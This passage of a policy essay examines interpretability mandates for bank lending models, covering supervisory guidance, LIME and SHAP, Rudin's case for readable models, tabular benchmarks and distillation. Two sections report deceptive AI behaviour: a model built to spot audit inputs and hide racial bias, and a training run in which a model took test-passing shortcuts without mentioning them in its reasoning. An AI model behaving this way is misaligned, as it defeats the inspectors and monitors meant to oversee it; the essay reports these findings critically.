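The OCC then partly filled the federal gap. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's new name for AI, announced a framework for examiners on 4 November. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and the uses it mentions include credit decisions. It suggests ranking systems by the potential consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given them, and how closely people oversee them, rather than by technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

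Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists nine possible factors in that ranking, including explainability, customer impact and whether the bank can reverse the decision. Because it includes customer impact, the OCC's framework is closer than SR 26-2 to the proposal's idea of high stakes. But opacity still only helps determine how much control a system needs, and this framework isn't enforceable either.

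### Would a distilled program still be a model?

The agencies also exclude from the definition of a model any deterministic rule-based processes and software that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. A process is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Software that rejects any application without a signature would be excluded, for example. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* describes the exclusion as a narrowing of the definition.

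This could matter a great deal to a distillation mandate. If a bank distils its default-prediction network into twelve if-then rules and switches the network off, its lawyers might argue that it now runs rule-based software and that SR 26-2 no longer applies.

They would probably be wrong. A network learned the cut-offs in the twelve rules statistically from loan records, and the bank uses the rules because it thinks they predict default, so both the design and the use rest on statistical theory. The fact that the rules are deterministic does not help the argument, because a trained network with fixed weights also normally gives the same applicant the same score every time.

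The lawyers have better arguments, though, that distilled programs fall outside SR 26-2. The guidance covers "complex" methods, and distillation is meant to produce something simple. It covers methods that produce quantitative estimates, but a rule list might return only "accept" or "refuse". The agencies also exclude "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", and it isn't clear whether this applies to arithmetic with a statistical origin. Read literally, the exclusion might cover even the four-line scorecard, which staff use by adding four numbers. The agencies probably didn't intend that, since the OCC discusses its old credit scoring guidance as part of the history of model risk management, which makes little sense if scorecards aren't models.

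An AI-written program could more easily fall outside the supervisors' requirements. If a bank asks a language model for sensible lending rules and never fits them to loan data, the language model is out of scope because it is generative AI, and the rules may be out of scope because no statistical theory supports them. The bank's lending would then depend on a program that anyone could read but nobody had checked against repayment records.

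If a program fell outside the supervisors' requirements for models, the law on refusal notices would still apply, and the agencies could still act against unsafe practices. But the bank would have less reason to have an independent expert challenge the program or to check its predictions against outcomes. It might even choose a rule list to avoid these checks. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a program derived from a model, or used in place of one, to get the same checks as a model.

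Britain's rules deal with this problem more directly. In supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, asks banks to consider extending their model controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if these don't count as models. The statement also lists explainability and interpretability among the factors a bank may consider when judging an AI model's complexity. A model that is hard to explain can therefore get closer scrutiny, but the statement doesn't ban it. Canada's Guideline E-23, due to take effect in May 2027, explicitly covers AI and machine learning and likewise treats explainability as a matter of degree that depends on a model's use and risk.

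British officials have also questioned human review of automated decisions, another popular safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought firms' overall accountability was more important than human review.

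### What the precedent supports

Finance is a weaker precedent for a mandate than its long use of scorecards suggests. Lenders adopted readable models, but their supervisors never required models to be readable. When the US agencies rewrote their guidance after fifteen years, they knew about neural networks and boosted trees, and they called for checks in proportion to risk.

That choice gives opponents of a mandate only limited support, because the agencies were mainly trying to protect banks. If a bank turns down someone who would have repaid, it loses a little interest, and the mistake doesn't show up in its outcomes analysis because there is no loan to track. A bank could follow SR 26-2 carefully, stay profitable, and go on refusing the same good borrowers for years. Someone who could read the model might notice a suspicious rule and ask the bank to test it.

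The precedent strongly supports independent challenge and comparing predictions with outcomes, whatever form the model takes. If a mandate required banks to publish twelve clear rules but let them drop those checks, their borrowers would be less protected against an outdated model.

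## Models interpretable by design and explanations added afterwards

A bank can keep its neural network and still meet the rules on refusal notices and model validation if it has a separate method for working out why the network refused somebody. If such methods were reliable, a distillation mandate would add little. Rudin argues that they are unreliable, and also unnecessary because a model simple enough to read would predict defaults just as well. Her objection to the explanations has held up better than her claim about accuracy, which newer models have made harder to defend.

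### How LIME and SHAP work

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It assumes that even a very complicated model behaves simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain why the network gave the refused applicant a score of 0.31, the software makes a few thousand altered copies of her application, perhaps with a lower card balance in one and a longer stay at her address in another. It runs all of them through the network and records the scores. Then it looks for a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that minimises

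Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

Here f(z) is the network's score for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's score for it, and π(z) is larger the more closely the copy resembles her real application. The weights in g are the explanation. If utilisation has the largest weight, the bank tells her that she uses too much of her card limits.

Somebody has to choose how quickly π shrinks with distance, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose the network penalises utilisation steeply between 80% and 90% but hardly at all elsewhere. At her utilisation of 85%, a narrow neighbourhood makes it look decisive, while a wide one makes it look minor. The copies are also random, so two runs on the same application can give different reasons.

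Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP in 2017. It uses Shapley attribution, which also works on boosted trees, to divide the gap between an applicant's score and some reference score among the inputs. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the network uses only two inputs and that the reference is one typical applicant, who scored 0.55. The bank runs all four combinations of the two people's values:

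| Card limits in use | Time at address | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0.55 |
| Hers | Typical | 0.41 |
| Typical | Hers | 0.51 |
| Hers | Hers | 0.31 |

Switching utilisation to her value first lowers the score by 0.14, and switching the address afterwards lowers it by another 0.10. In the opposite order, the address lowers it by 0.04 and utilisation by 0.20. SHAP averages the two orders, so it assigns 0.17 to utilisation and 0.07 to the address, which add up to the whole gap of 0.24. Real software normally averages over many reference applicants as well. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software often estimates the shares instead of computing them exactly.

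These shares are correct by SHAP's definition, but they could easily mislead her. The table shows that with a typical stay at her address, she would have scored 0.41 and got the loan. From the shares, she might conclude that a typical stay would have added only 0.07 and brought her to 0.38, still below the cut-off of 0.40. The two inputs interact, and a single number for each input can't show that interaction.

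### Explanations that hid a biased model

LIME and SHAP both test the network on invented applications. LIME might, for example, combine an age of 22 with a 20-year credit record. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues used this to hide discrimination in models for three datasets, which covered reoffending in Florida, crime in US communities and loans in Germany. For the reoffending data, they built a model that made its predictions from race alone, then combined it with a second model trained to tell real records from artificial ones. The combined system applied the racist rule to real defendants but switched to a harmless rule, based on an irrelevant input, when it detected an artificial record.

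LIME correctly ranked race as the most important input when the model was not disguised, but ranked the irrelevant input first when it was. The disguise was less effective against SHAP, though SHAP's explanations still often made a model that used race to judge real people look harmless.

This deception took deliberate fraud, so it isn't evidence that an honest bank's explanations are wrong. It matters to regulators because the banks with the most to hide would supply the explanations. An inspector who relied on those explanations would have missed the bias. An inspector with the whole system's code might have found the detector, and one with the real predictions could have caught the bias by comparing them across races, without LIME or SHAP. The same trick is much harder with a scorecard, since race would have to appear on the card.

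### Rudin's argument against explanations

In her 2018 paper, Rudin argues that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary, so if a bank still needs its black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. She adds that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, nobody can be sure that a particular explanation isn't among the other 10%, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. She also says that on structured data with meaningful inputs, complex models and much simpler ones often show no significant difference in performance. If that is true, the bank may be risking a wrong explanation without getting better performance.

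The argument works well against a single simple copy of the whole model, but less well against SHAP, whose shares add up to the model's actual output when the software computes them exactly. SHAP reproduced the refused applicant's score but left out the interaction. This omission is closer to another complaint in the same paper, that explanations can leave out so much that they no longer make sense. She would prefer to call many of them "summaries of predictions".

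It also seems too quick to conclude that an explanation that is wrong somewhere is untrustworthy everywhere, because the bank has both models and can compare their outputs on each application to find where they disagree. But it can't tell from matching outputs whether the explanation gives the original model's reasons. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica mistook an explanation's reasons for the model's own when it examined COMPAS, the risk score that US courts use. ProPublica built a linear model of the scores that included race, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal record, because COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and a linear imitation could have used race to approximate effects it couldn't otherwise capture.

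So the argument is strongest where somebody has to rely on the stated reasons, as in a refusal notice or an appeal. Engineers looking for faults can make do with an explanation added afterwards. She describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicates the type of machine, not the patient's illness. She grants that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this fault.

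### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin defends the premise about accuracy without assuming that the world is simple, an assumption with no obvious justification. For any dataset, she considers the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Statisticians call this the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and its members vary a lot, it probably contains at least one model that people can read.

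Noise is what makes the set large. Suppose a complex model and a scorecard disagree about 10% of borrowers, and the complex model is right about those borrowers with probability q. The difference in accuracy between the two models is then

10% × (2q − 1)

If borrowers were perfectly predictable and the complex model had found the pattern, it would be right about every disputed borrower (q = 1), and the scorecard would be ten percentage points less accurate. But repayment also depends on redundancies, illnesses and divorces that no application form records. If the complex model is right about 55% of the disputed borrowers, it is only one percentage point more accurate than the scorecard. A test on 1,000 old loans would include about 100 disputed cases, and the complex model would be right about 55 of them, give or take five. In nearly one such test in five, the scorecard would do as well as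 the complex model or better.

This shows why a simple model loses little when outcomes are noisy, but not that a good simple model exists. In 2018 Rudin offered that as a conjecture, introduced with "I suspect". By the time of her Senate statement, she could point to mathematical proofs. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023), by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues, describes one way that noise can lead to good simple models. Noisy outcomes make complex models fit accidents in the training data, which analysts notice when they test the models on other data. They respond by moving to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the candidates perform close to the best. The result depends on assumptions about the noise and about how analysts behave, so it gives a reason to search for a simple model but does not guarantee that the search will succeed.

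The argument also gets weaker with more data. A lender with a million old loans would have about 100,000 disputed cases and could easily measure a one-point gap. The scorecard would then count as "equally accurate" only if the gap fell within the margin somebody chose.

A large Rashomon set has an awkward side for inspectors too. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) deals with additive models, which have the form

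f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

Each term is a curve for one input, or a heat map for a pair, so people can look at the terms one at a time. Several of these models can predict about equally well but have visibly different curves. One might show default risk rising steadily with utilisation, while another shows it jumping at 70%. An inspector who reads either model learns what it does, but not necessarily how borrowers behave. Rudin sees the range of models as an advantage because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. However, a bank could also use that freedom to choose the one that looks best to its regulator.

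### Loans, reoffending and seizures

The best-known test in lending is a competition that the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018 with Google and several universities. Entrants received records of roughly 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit and had to predict who would default. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it because, according to Rudin, the organisers didn't think an accurate interpretable model was possible. Her team submitted an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes. In 2022, newer algorithms used the same data to produce models that fit on an index card and were, she says, as accurate as deep learning.

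This is good evidence about that dataset. But credit analysts had already done much of the analysis, because its inputs were summaries they had designed over many years. One of them, ExternalRiskEstimate, was itself a consolidated risk rating. A short card that includes such a rating relies partly on another model that the reader can't see.

Rudin gives the example of a three-rule list for predicting reoffending, which an algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from the same county, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms also give clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries,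 about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The comparison is strong evidence against COMPAS but weaker evidence against black boxes in general, because COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model and was designed by experts by hand. However, Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning and interpretable models predicted reoffending about equally well.

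The most practical example comes from intensive care, where patients can have seizures that only a recording of the brain's electrical activity will reveal. Neurologists and computer scientists, including Rudin's lab, developed a score called 2HELPS2B to estimate the risk. An algorithm chose the items and the points:

| What the neurologist finds | Points |
|---|---|
| A pattern faster than 2 cycles per second | 1 |
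| Isolated epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns, mostly on one side of the brain | 1 |
| Fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The estimated risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − points)), which is about 5% for a patient with no points, 50% with three and 95% with six. Aaron Struck, Berk Ustun and colleagues (2017) built the score from 5,427 recordings. Given one patient who had a seizure and one who didn't, it ranked the first higher about 82% of the time. She told the Senate that no one could build a more accurate black box from the same patient data, and that doctors could use the score only because they understood it.

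That claim covers "this patient data", meaning findings that neurologists had already extracted from the raw trace. Reading the trace takes years of training, and the score is easy to inspect partly because people do that difficult work beforehand. A neural network that worked from the trace itself might detect things the six items miss.

### Comparisons with newer models

Since 2018 the competition has become much stronger. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees generally outperform deep neural networks on tabular data, so matching the accuracy of deep learning is a rather weak standard. A newer rival is the tabular foundation model, a large network that its developers train in advance on a great many tables. The bank gives the network the old loans together with the new application, and the network predicts the outcome straight away.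 It often needs no further training, so its weights need not contain any information about the bank's borrowers.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the main public leaderboard, compares 16 types of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It ranks the models by Elo, the rating system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets. One of the 16 is the Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern additive model and one of the strongest interpretable methods. In a TabArena ranking reported in *xRFM* (2025), it scored 1168 after tuning, against 1441 for CatBoost, a popular type of boosted trees. With that lead, CatBoost should win on about 83% of datasets.

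*TabAbax* (2026) includes results from November 2026 for another benchmark, Beyond Arena, with 98 classification datasets. Classification covers yes-or-no questions such as whether a borrower will default. The last column gives the average amount by which the best method on each dataset cut the listed model's error:

| Model | Type | Elo | Possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1405 | 9.7% |
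| CatBoost (tuned, several versions combined) | Boosted trees | 1169 | 20.6% |
| Linear (tuned, several versions combined) | Close relative of a scorecard | 949 | 31.0% |

On these ratings, the linear model would lose to CatBoost on 78% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on 93%. The gap is wider when the task is to predict an amount. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a foundation model ranked first on the full TabArena benchmark and on each of the four subsets it lists.

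Elo counts wins but not their size, so a model that is always 0.1 points better gets a very high rating. *TabTune* (2025) is more informative because it reports accuracy. It puts foundation models at around 85% to 88%, typically two to four percentage points above boosted trees, and calls the improvement moderate. If a bank's data resembled the average benchmark, every two points would mean 400 fewer mistakes on 20,000 applications a year.

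These averages may not be a fair test of Rudin's claim. They mix noisy outcomes with fairly predictable ones, and her claim covers only uncertain outcomes, where the gap should be smaller. Erickson and colleagues also left out data that change over time, although a lender always uses old loans to predict new ones. And they tested every model without improving the inputs, though they say improving them could change the ranking.

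That last choice removes what Rudin considers the main advantage of a readable model. When she was predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and starting again. Her most accurate predictors were simple in the end. Her point about messy data is fair, though a team could also use a readable model to clean the data and then train boosted trees on the result.

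Smaller studies partly support her view. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but only by a limited amount. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In classification, no method was reliably best, and no measurable property of a dataset predicted which one would win. The methods that search hardest for a short model took significantly longer to train. A bank that wants a good readable model therefore has to try several methods, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that no such model exists.

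"Usually equally accurate" is therefore too strong as a general claim about tabular data in late 2026. It is more defensible to say that a readable model usually comes close when outcomes are noisy and analysts have prepared the inputs well, as in credit scoring. The remaining gap in accuracy determines how many banks qualify for the exception under Rudin's rule, and it is the accuracy that banks would lose under a strict mandate.

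### Images and text

Models are easier to make interpretable when the data are tabular, because each column already means something. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless even if it were accurate. Rudin accepts that images, speech and language benefit from very complex models. For images, she offers the prototype network, a neural network whose last stage is easier to read.

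Rudin's example is a network that identifies birds. During training, it picks out small parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it scores how closely parts of the image resemble each prototype, adds up the weighted scores for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total. A person can look at the matched patches and see which parts the network compared. Unlike LIME's weights, these scores are what the network uses to decide. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train.

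These models would still fail a strict distillation mandate. The final step, which adds up the similarity scores, is as clear as a scorecard, but an ordinary deep network computes each score. If the network gives two throats a similarity of 3.9, the inspector can't tell whether it matched the colour, the texture or the lighting. On a medical scan, the inspector might not be able to tell whether it had matched a tumour or a smudge.

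In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) make a similar compromise for tabular data. They replace the last layer of a tabular foundation model so that every prediction is a visible weighted average of past outcomes. A refused loan applicant could learn, for example, that her score rests mainly on twelve earlier borrowers, nine of whom defaulted. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed on par with existing foundation models. But the network still computes which borrowers count as similar to her in a way that nobody can read.

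Her proposals to the Senate include nothing for free text that is comparable to a scorecard or even a prototype network. If lawmakers wanted inspectable programs for free text, they would need a way to replace large parts of a language model with code.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to requiring that medical AI be interpretable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation. Many other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. He thinks patients' protection comes from careful testing of whether treatments work. Likewise, he thinks developers should show that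 an AI system is accurate and reliable for a specific task, and regulators shouldn't make them give up accuracy so that people can understand the system.

This argument is serious, and it applies beyond medicine. A readable rule, like a neat theory of disease, can be persuasive because it sounds sensible, and people may test it less carefully as a result.

One reply is that a model's accuracy may change when the model moves to another hospital, whereas a drug stays the same. The network that relied on the word "portable" could do well where sicker patients get portable X-rays and fail where every patient gets one. London could answer that each hospital should test the model on its own patients. That is right but expensive, and the fault would have been obvious to anyone who could see what the model was using.

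Doctors and judges also have to combine a model's output with information the model doesn't use. Rudin notes that COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and she suspects that many don't realise this. If they could read how the score was calculated, they would see the omission and could decide how much to adjust. A doctor who learns something that isn't in a patient's records has to make the same kind of adjustment.

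London's remedy, testing, faces a larger problem in lending. Doctors can compare patients who take a drug with those who don't, but a bank can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Testing will therefore tend to miss wrongful refusals, the error that matters most to those people. London's argument is strongest when someone eventually learns the right answer in every case, as with many diagnoses. Even then, it is no reason to prefer a black box to an equally accurate readable model.

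### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer are still black boxes. If a bank asks one to assess an application, it may write several paragraphs about the applicant's card debt and then recommend refusal. This text isn't quite a post-hoc explanation, because the model writes it first and uses it in producing the answer. But the model can also respond to things in the application that the text never mentions.

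An accident at Google gives some idea of how a model's written reasoning can stop matching what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high mark without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and wasn't part of any production model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

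Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. An inspector who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest, even though the number of silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

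The result comes from one small run. Before the penalty took effect, the model's written reasoning included nearly nine in ten shortcuts, so it was a useful place to look for problems. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But that rate is still too low for a refusal notice, which has to state the real reasons. And a law that judged lenders by their models' written reasoning would tempt developers to train the models until the reasoning looked acceptable, which is roughly what Google did by mistake.

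## Training a simple model to copy a complex one

A bank that can't trust explanations of its neural network could train a small, readable model to give the same answers and use that model instead. Researchers have studied this kind of distillation since the 1990s. It works well on simple tasks, but a copy can match the network's answers in almost every case and still be wrong in the cases where mistakes matter most.

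### From network to decision tree

Suppose the bank wants a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions where each answer leads to another question or to a final decision. It first collects inputs, perhaps 50,000 past applications. The tree will learn from the network's answers rather than from how the loans turned out, so the bank can include people it refused. It can also invent applications, although, as with LIME, some of these may describe people who couldn't exist.

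The bank then runs every application through the network and records the scores. A standard algorithm tries many questions, such as whether utilisation is above 72%, and picks the one that best separates the applications the network accepts from those it refuses. It then splits each resulting group in the same way until the tree reaches a size limit. Finally, the bank runs both models on 10,000 applications that it held back. If the models agree on 9,700, the tree's fidelity is 97%.

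The network's scores can be better training material than the repayment records. If a borrower with an 88% chance of repaying loses her job and defaults, the records show only the default. Among 100 borrowers with that same chance, the records could easily show 6 defaults or 18, and a tree might fit this chance variation as if it were a pattern. A good network, trained on many similar borrowers, gives all 100 similar scores. Scores also separate an applicant at 0.41, just above the cut-off of 0.40, from one at 0.95, though the bank accepts both.

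Developers can combine the two kinds of training material. Vengertsev and Sherman (2024), in *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, describe a student that minimises

α × (error against the true answers) + (1 − α) × (error against the teacher's scores)

With α at 1, the student trains only on the correct answers, and with α at 0, only on the teacher's outputs. The researchers' students were small neural networks, which are no more readable than the teacher, but one of their findings is relevant to readable students too. On three of six language tasks, the student's confidence in individual cases differed from the teacher's by more than the researchers' limit until they retuned the training. On one of these tasks, the two models' overall patterns of confidence looked much the same, and the researchers found the problem only when they compared the models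 case by case.

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published an early method for extracting decision trees from neural networks in 1996. Each question in a tree splits the data, so after ten even splits, 50,000 applications leave only about 49 in each group. Their method generated extra inputs for the branches with little data and got the network's answers to them. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the term "distillation" and the use of graded scores, mainly for making smaller networks. Two years later, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton trained a "soft" decision tree to copy a network that read handwritten digits. Learning from the network's graded scores raised the tree's accuracy from about 94% to about 97%, while the network's accuracy exceeded 99%.

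A soft tree sends each input down every branch at once, with different weights, which makes it hard to read. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) give examples of trees that balance a pole on a moving cart. Their ordinary tree starts by checking whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.8, while the soft tree starts with a weighted sum of all four measurements.

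### VIPER

Copying is harder when each decision affects what happens next. Suppose a simple model learns to steer a car from recordings of a network's driving. The network keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings have few examples of recovering from the edge. One small error takes the simple model to the edge, where it has had little training and makes bigger errors.

An earlier method called DAgger deals with this by letting the student drive, recording what the teacher would have done at each moment, and retraining the student on the enlarged data. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on it with a method called VIPER, which concentrates on the moments when a mistake would be costly. It uses the teacher's estimates of future reward, written Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and gives each situation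 the weight

Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, worst action)

If the worst action would lose 100 points at a junction but only one point on an empty road, the junction gets 100 times the weight. VIPER then repeats four steps:

1. Play several games, using the teacher in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Record what the teacher would do in every situation that came up, and add this to the earlier records.
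3. Draw a training sample from the records, favouring situations with large weights.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing.

Bastani and colleagues use an invented game to show why agreement with the teacher is a poor target on its own. In one version, a player starts in the middle of a long corridor. A side door near the left end leads to a prize of 300 points, and the right end has a prize of 299.5. The teacher walks left and takes the door. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher at every step except the door but wins nothing, while one that always walks right wins 299.5 points despite disagreeing at almost every step.

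In the Atari game Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games and produced a tree with 769 nodes, counting both questions and final decisions. Both the tree and its teacher got the maximum score. DAgger's tree needed 7,967 nodes to match that score. But the teacher worked from the screen image, while the VIPER tree was given the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers.

The researchers wanted small trees mainly because software can check them. They built a simpler version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, and distilled a network of 600 neurons (according to Bastani and colleagues' poster) into a tree with 31 nodes. The network and the tree both played perfectly in tests. They then used a solver, a program that searches for inputs meeting logical conditions, to look for any permitted starting position from which the tree would lose. It found one in under five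 seconds. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

The network did not fail from that position, so the copying had introduced a fault that ordinary testing missed. But the researchers repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. They had no such proof for the network, which might have failed from some other position.

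The proof depended on exact equations for the ball's motion, and nobody has equations like that for borrowers. A solver could prove that a lending tree never favours an applicant for missing a payment, but not that the people it accepts will repay. Software can check a tree of 769 nodes, but few people could keep it in their heads, so VIPER's larger trees come closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro want than to what Rudin wants.

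### Harder tasks since 2018

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks for ten control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 final decisions. These are the average scores for five of them:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
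| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did about as well as the networks on the easier tasks but scored only 56% and 46% as much on the last two. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the spacecraft network had learned accidental details of its training, which the simpler tree left out. A larger tree can get closer on the running robot, where VIPER's tree scored 96% as much as its own, weaker teacher but had 9,757 nodes.

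Ringer and Tokic then made the trees smaller. The pole-balancing tree still performed well with only six final decisions. On a version of the spacecraft task with finer controls, a tree with 1,024 final decisions got 90% of the network's score and one with 32 got 78%, though scores varied a lot from one landing to the next.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) tested about 40,000 distilled students, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. The students almost always matched their teachers on simple control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. Some fairly simple students solved Pong or the running-robot task, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game that takes 180 numbers to describe at each moment.

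Part of the difficulty is that each question in an ordinary tree compares one number with a fixed threshold, so the tree needs many questions to determine whether the ball is above the paddle. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that allows questions about the difference between two numbers, then converts the tree into a Python program that people can edit.

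A loan application with 20 columns is closer in size to the simple control tasks than to Seaquest, and the bank makes one decision about it instead of hundreds in a row. Both differences are encouraging for distillation in lending, but results from games and simulated robots can't show how well it would work on a real bank's neural network.

### What a fidelity figure hides

A student with 98% fidelity disagrees with its teacher on 20,000 of every million decisions. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so their accuracy can differ by at most 2 percentage points. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the student is right between 88% and 92% of the time. But equal accuracy doesn't imply high fidelity. Two models that are each right about 90% of borrowers disagree on 20% of them if they never make a mistake about the same person, and on 18% if their mistakes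 are independent.

When an event is rare, a useless student model can have high fidelity. If a fraud-detection network flags 1% of card payments, a program that never flags anything agrees with it 99% of the time. A regulator should therefore compare any fidelity figure with that of the simplest possible rule.

An average can also hide a group for which the student copies the network poorly. Suppose the bank's tree agrees with the network on 99% of applicants with long credit records but only 80% of those with short ones. If 5% of applicants have short records, overall fidelity is 98%. If the bank then launches a phone app and half its applicants have short records, overall fidelity drops to 89.5%, though neither model has changed.

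In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) ran into the limits of fidelity when they tried to show that a team of drones was safe. Five simulated drones, each controlled by a neural network, searched a grid for three targets. The researchers distilled the networks into decision trees of about 1,800 questions per drone, with 97.9% fidelity. Software calculated from the trees that the risk of a collision was 0.3% per mission, below the researchers' limit of 1%.

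They wanted this result to apply to the networks as well. In the worst case, every disagreement could cause a collision, so over a mission of 200 steps the networks' risk could be as high as

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

Since no probability can be more than 1, this guarantees nothing. The researchers therefore simulated 10,000 missions with the networks themselves, and found collisions in 0.2%. Only 7% of the disagreements happened when drones were close to colliding, which helps explain why the real risk was so far below the worst case. But the researchers could have measured the collision rate without any trees. The safety results also covered only random starting positions, not unusual ones such as a tight cluster.

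### Which model makes the decision

If the drones flew using the trees, the safety analysis would apply to the system in use, so differences between the trees and the networks would no longer matter for safety. The analysis would still rely on approximations of how nearby drones behave. The drones would also perform somewhat worse. The analysis gave the trees a 43.8% chance of finding all three targets in time, while the networks found them in time in 48.2% of simulated missions.

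Likewise, if a bank uses the tree to make lending decisions, regulators should care mainly about how well the tree predicts repayment and how it treats different groups, and less about how closely it matches a network the bank has switched off. The tree needs its own tests because copying can introduce new faults, as it did in the simplified Pong.

If the bank makes decisions with the network and shows the tree to an auditor, the tree is only a post-hoc explanation, and it is wrong about the system wherever the two disagree. Distillation would therefore be much less useful under a law that let banks keep using their networks and file distilled trees with the regulator than under one that required banks to make decisions with the trees.

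### Fitting the tree directly

If the tree is going to make the decisions, the bank may not need a teacher model. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared VIPER with a method that searches directly for the tree that earns the most reward. Trees were limited to eight final decisions, and each method had up to two hours. The direct method equalled or beat VIPER on 11 of 13 small tasks.

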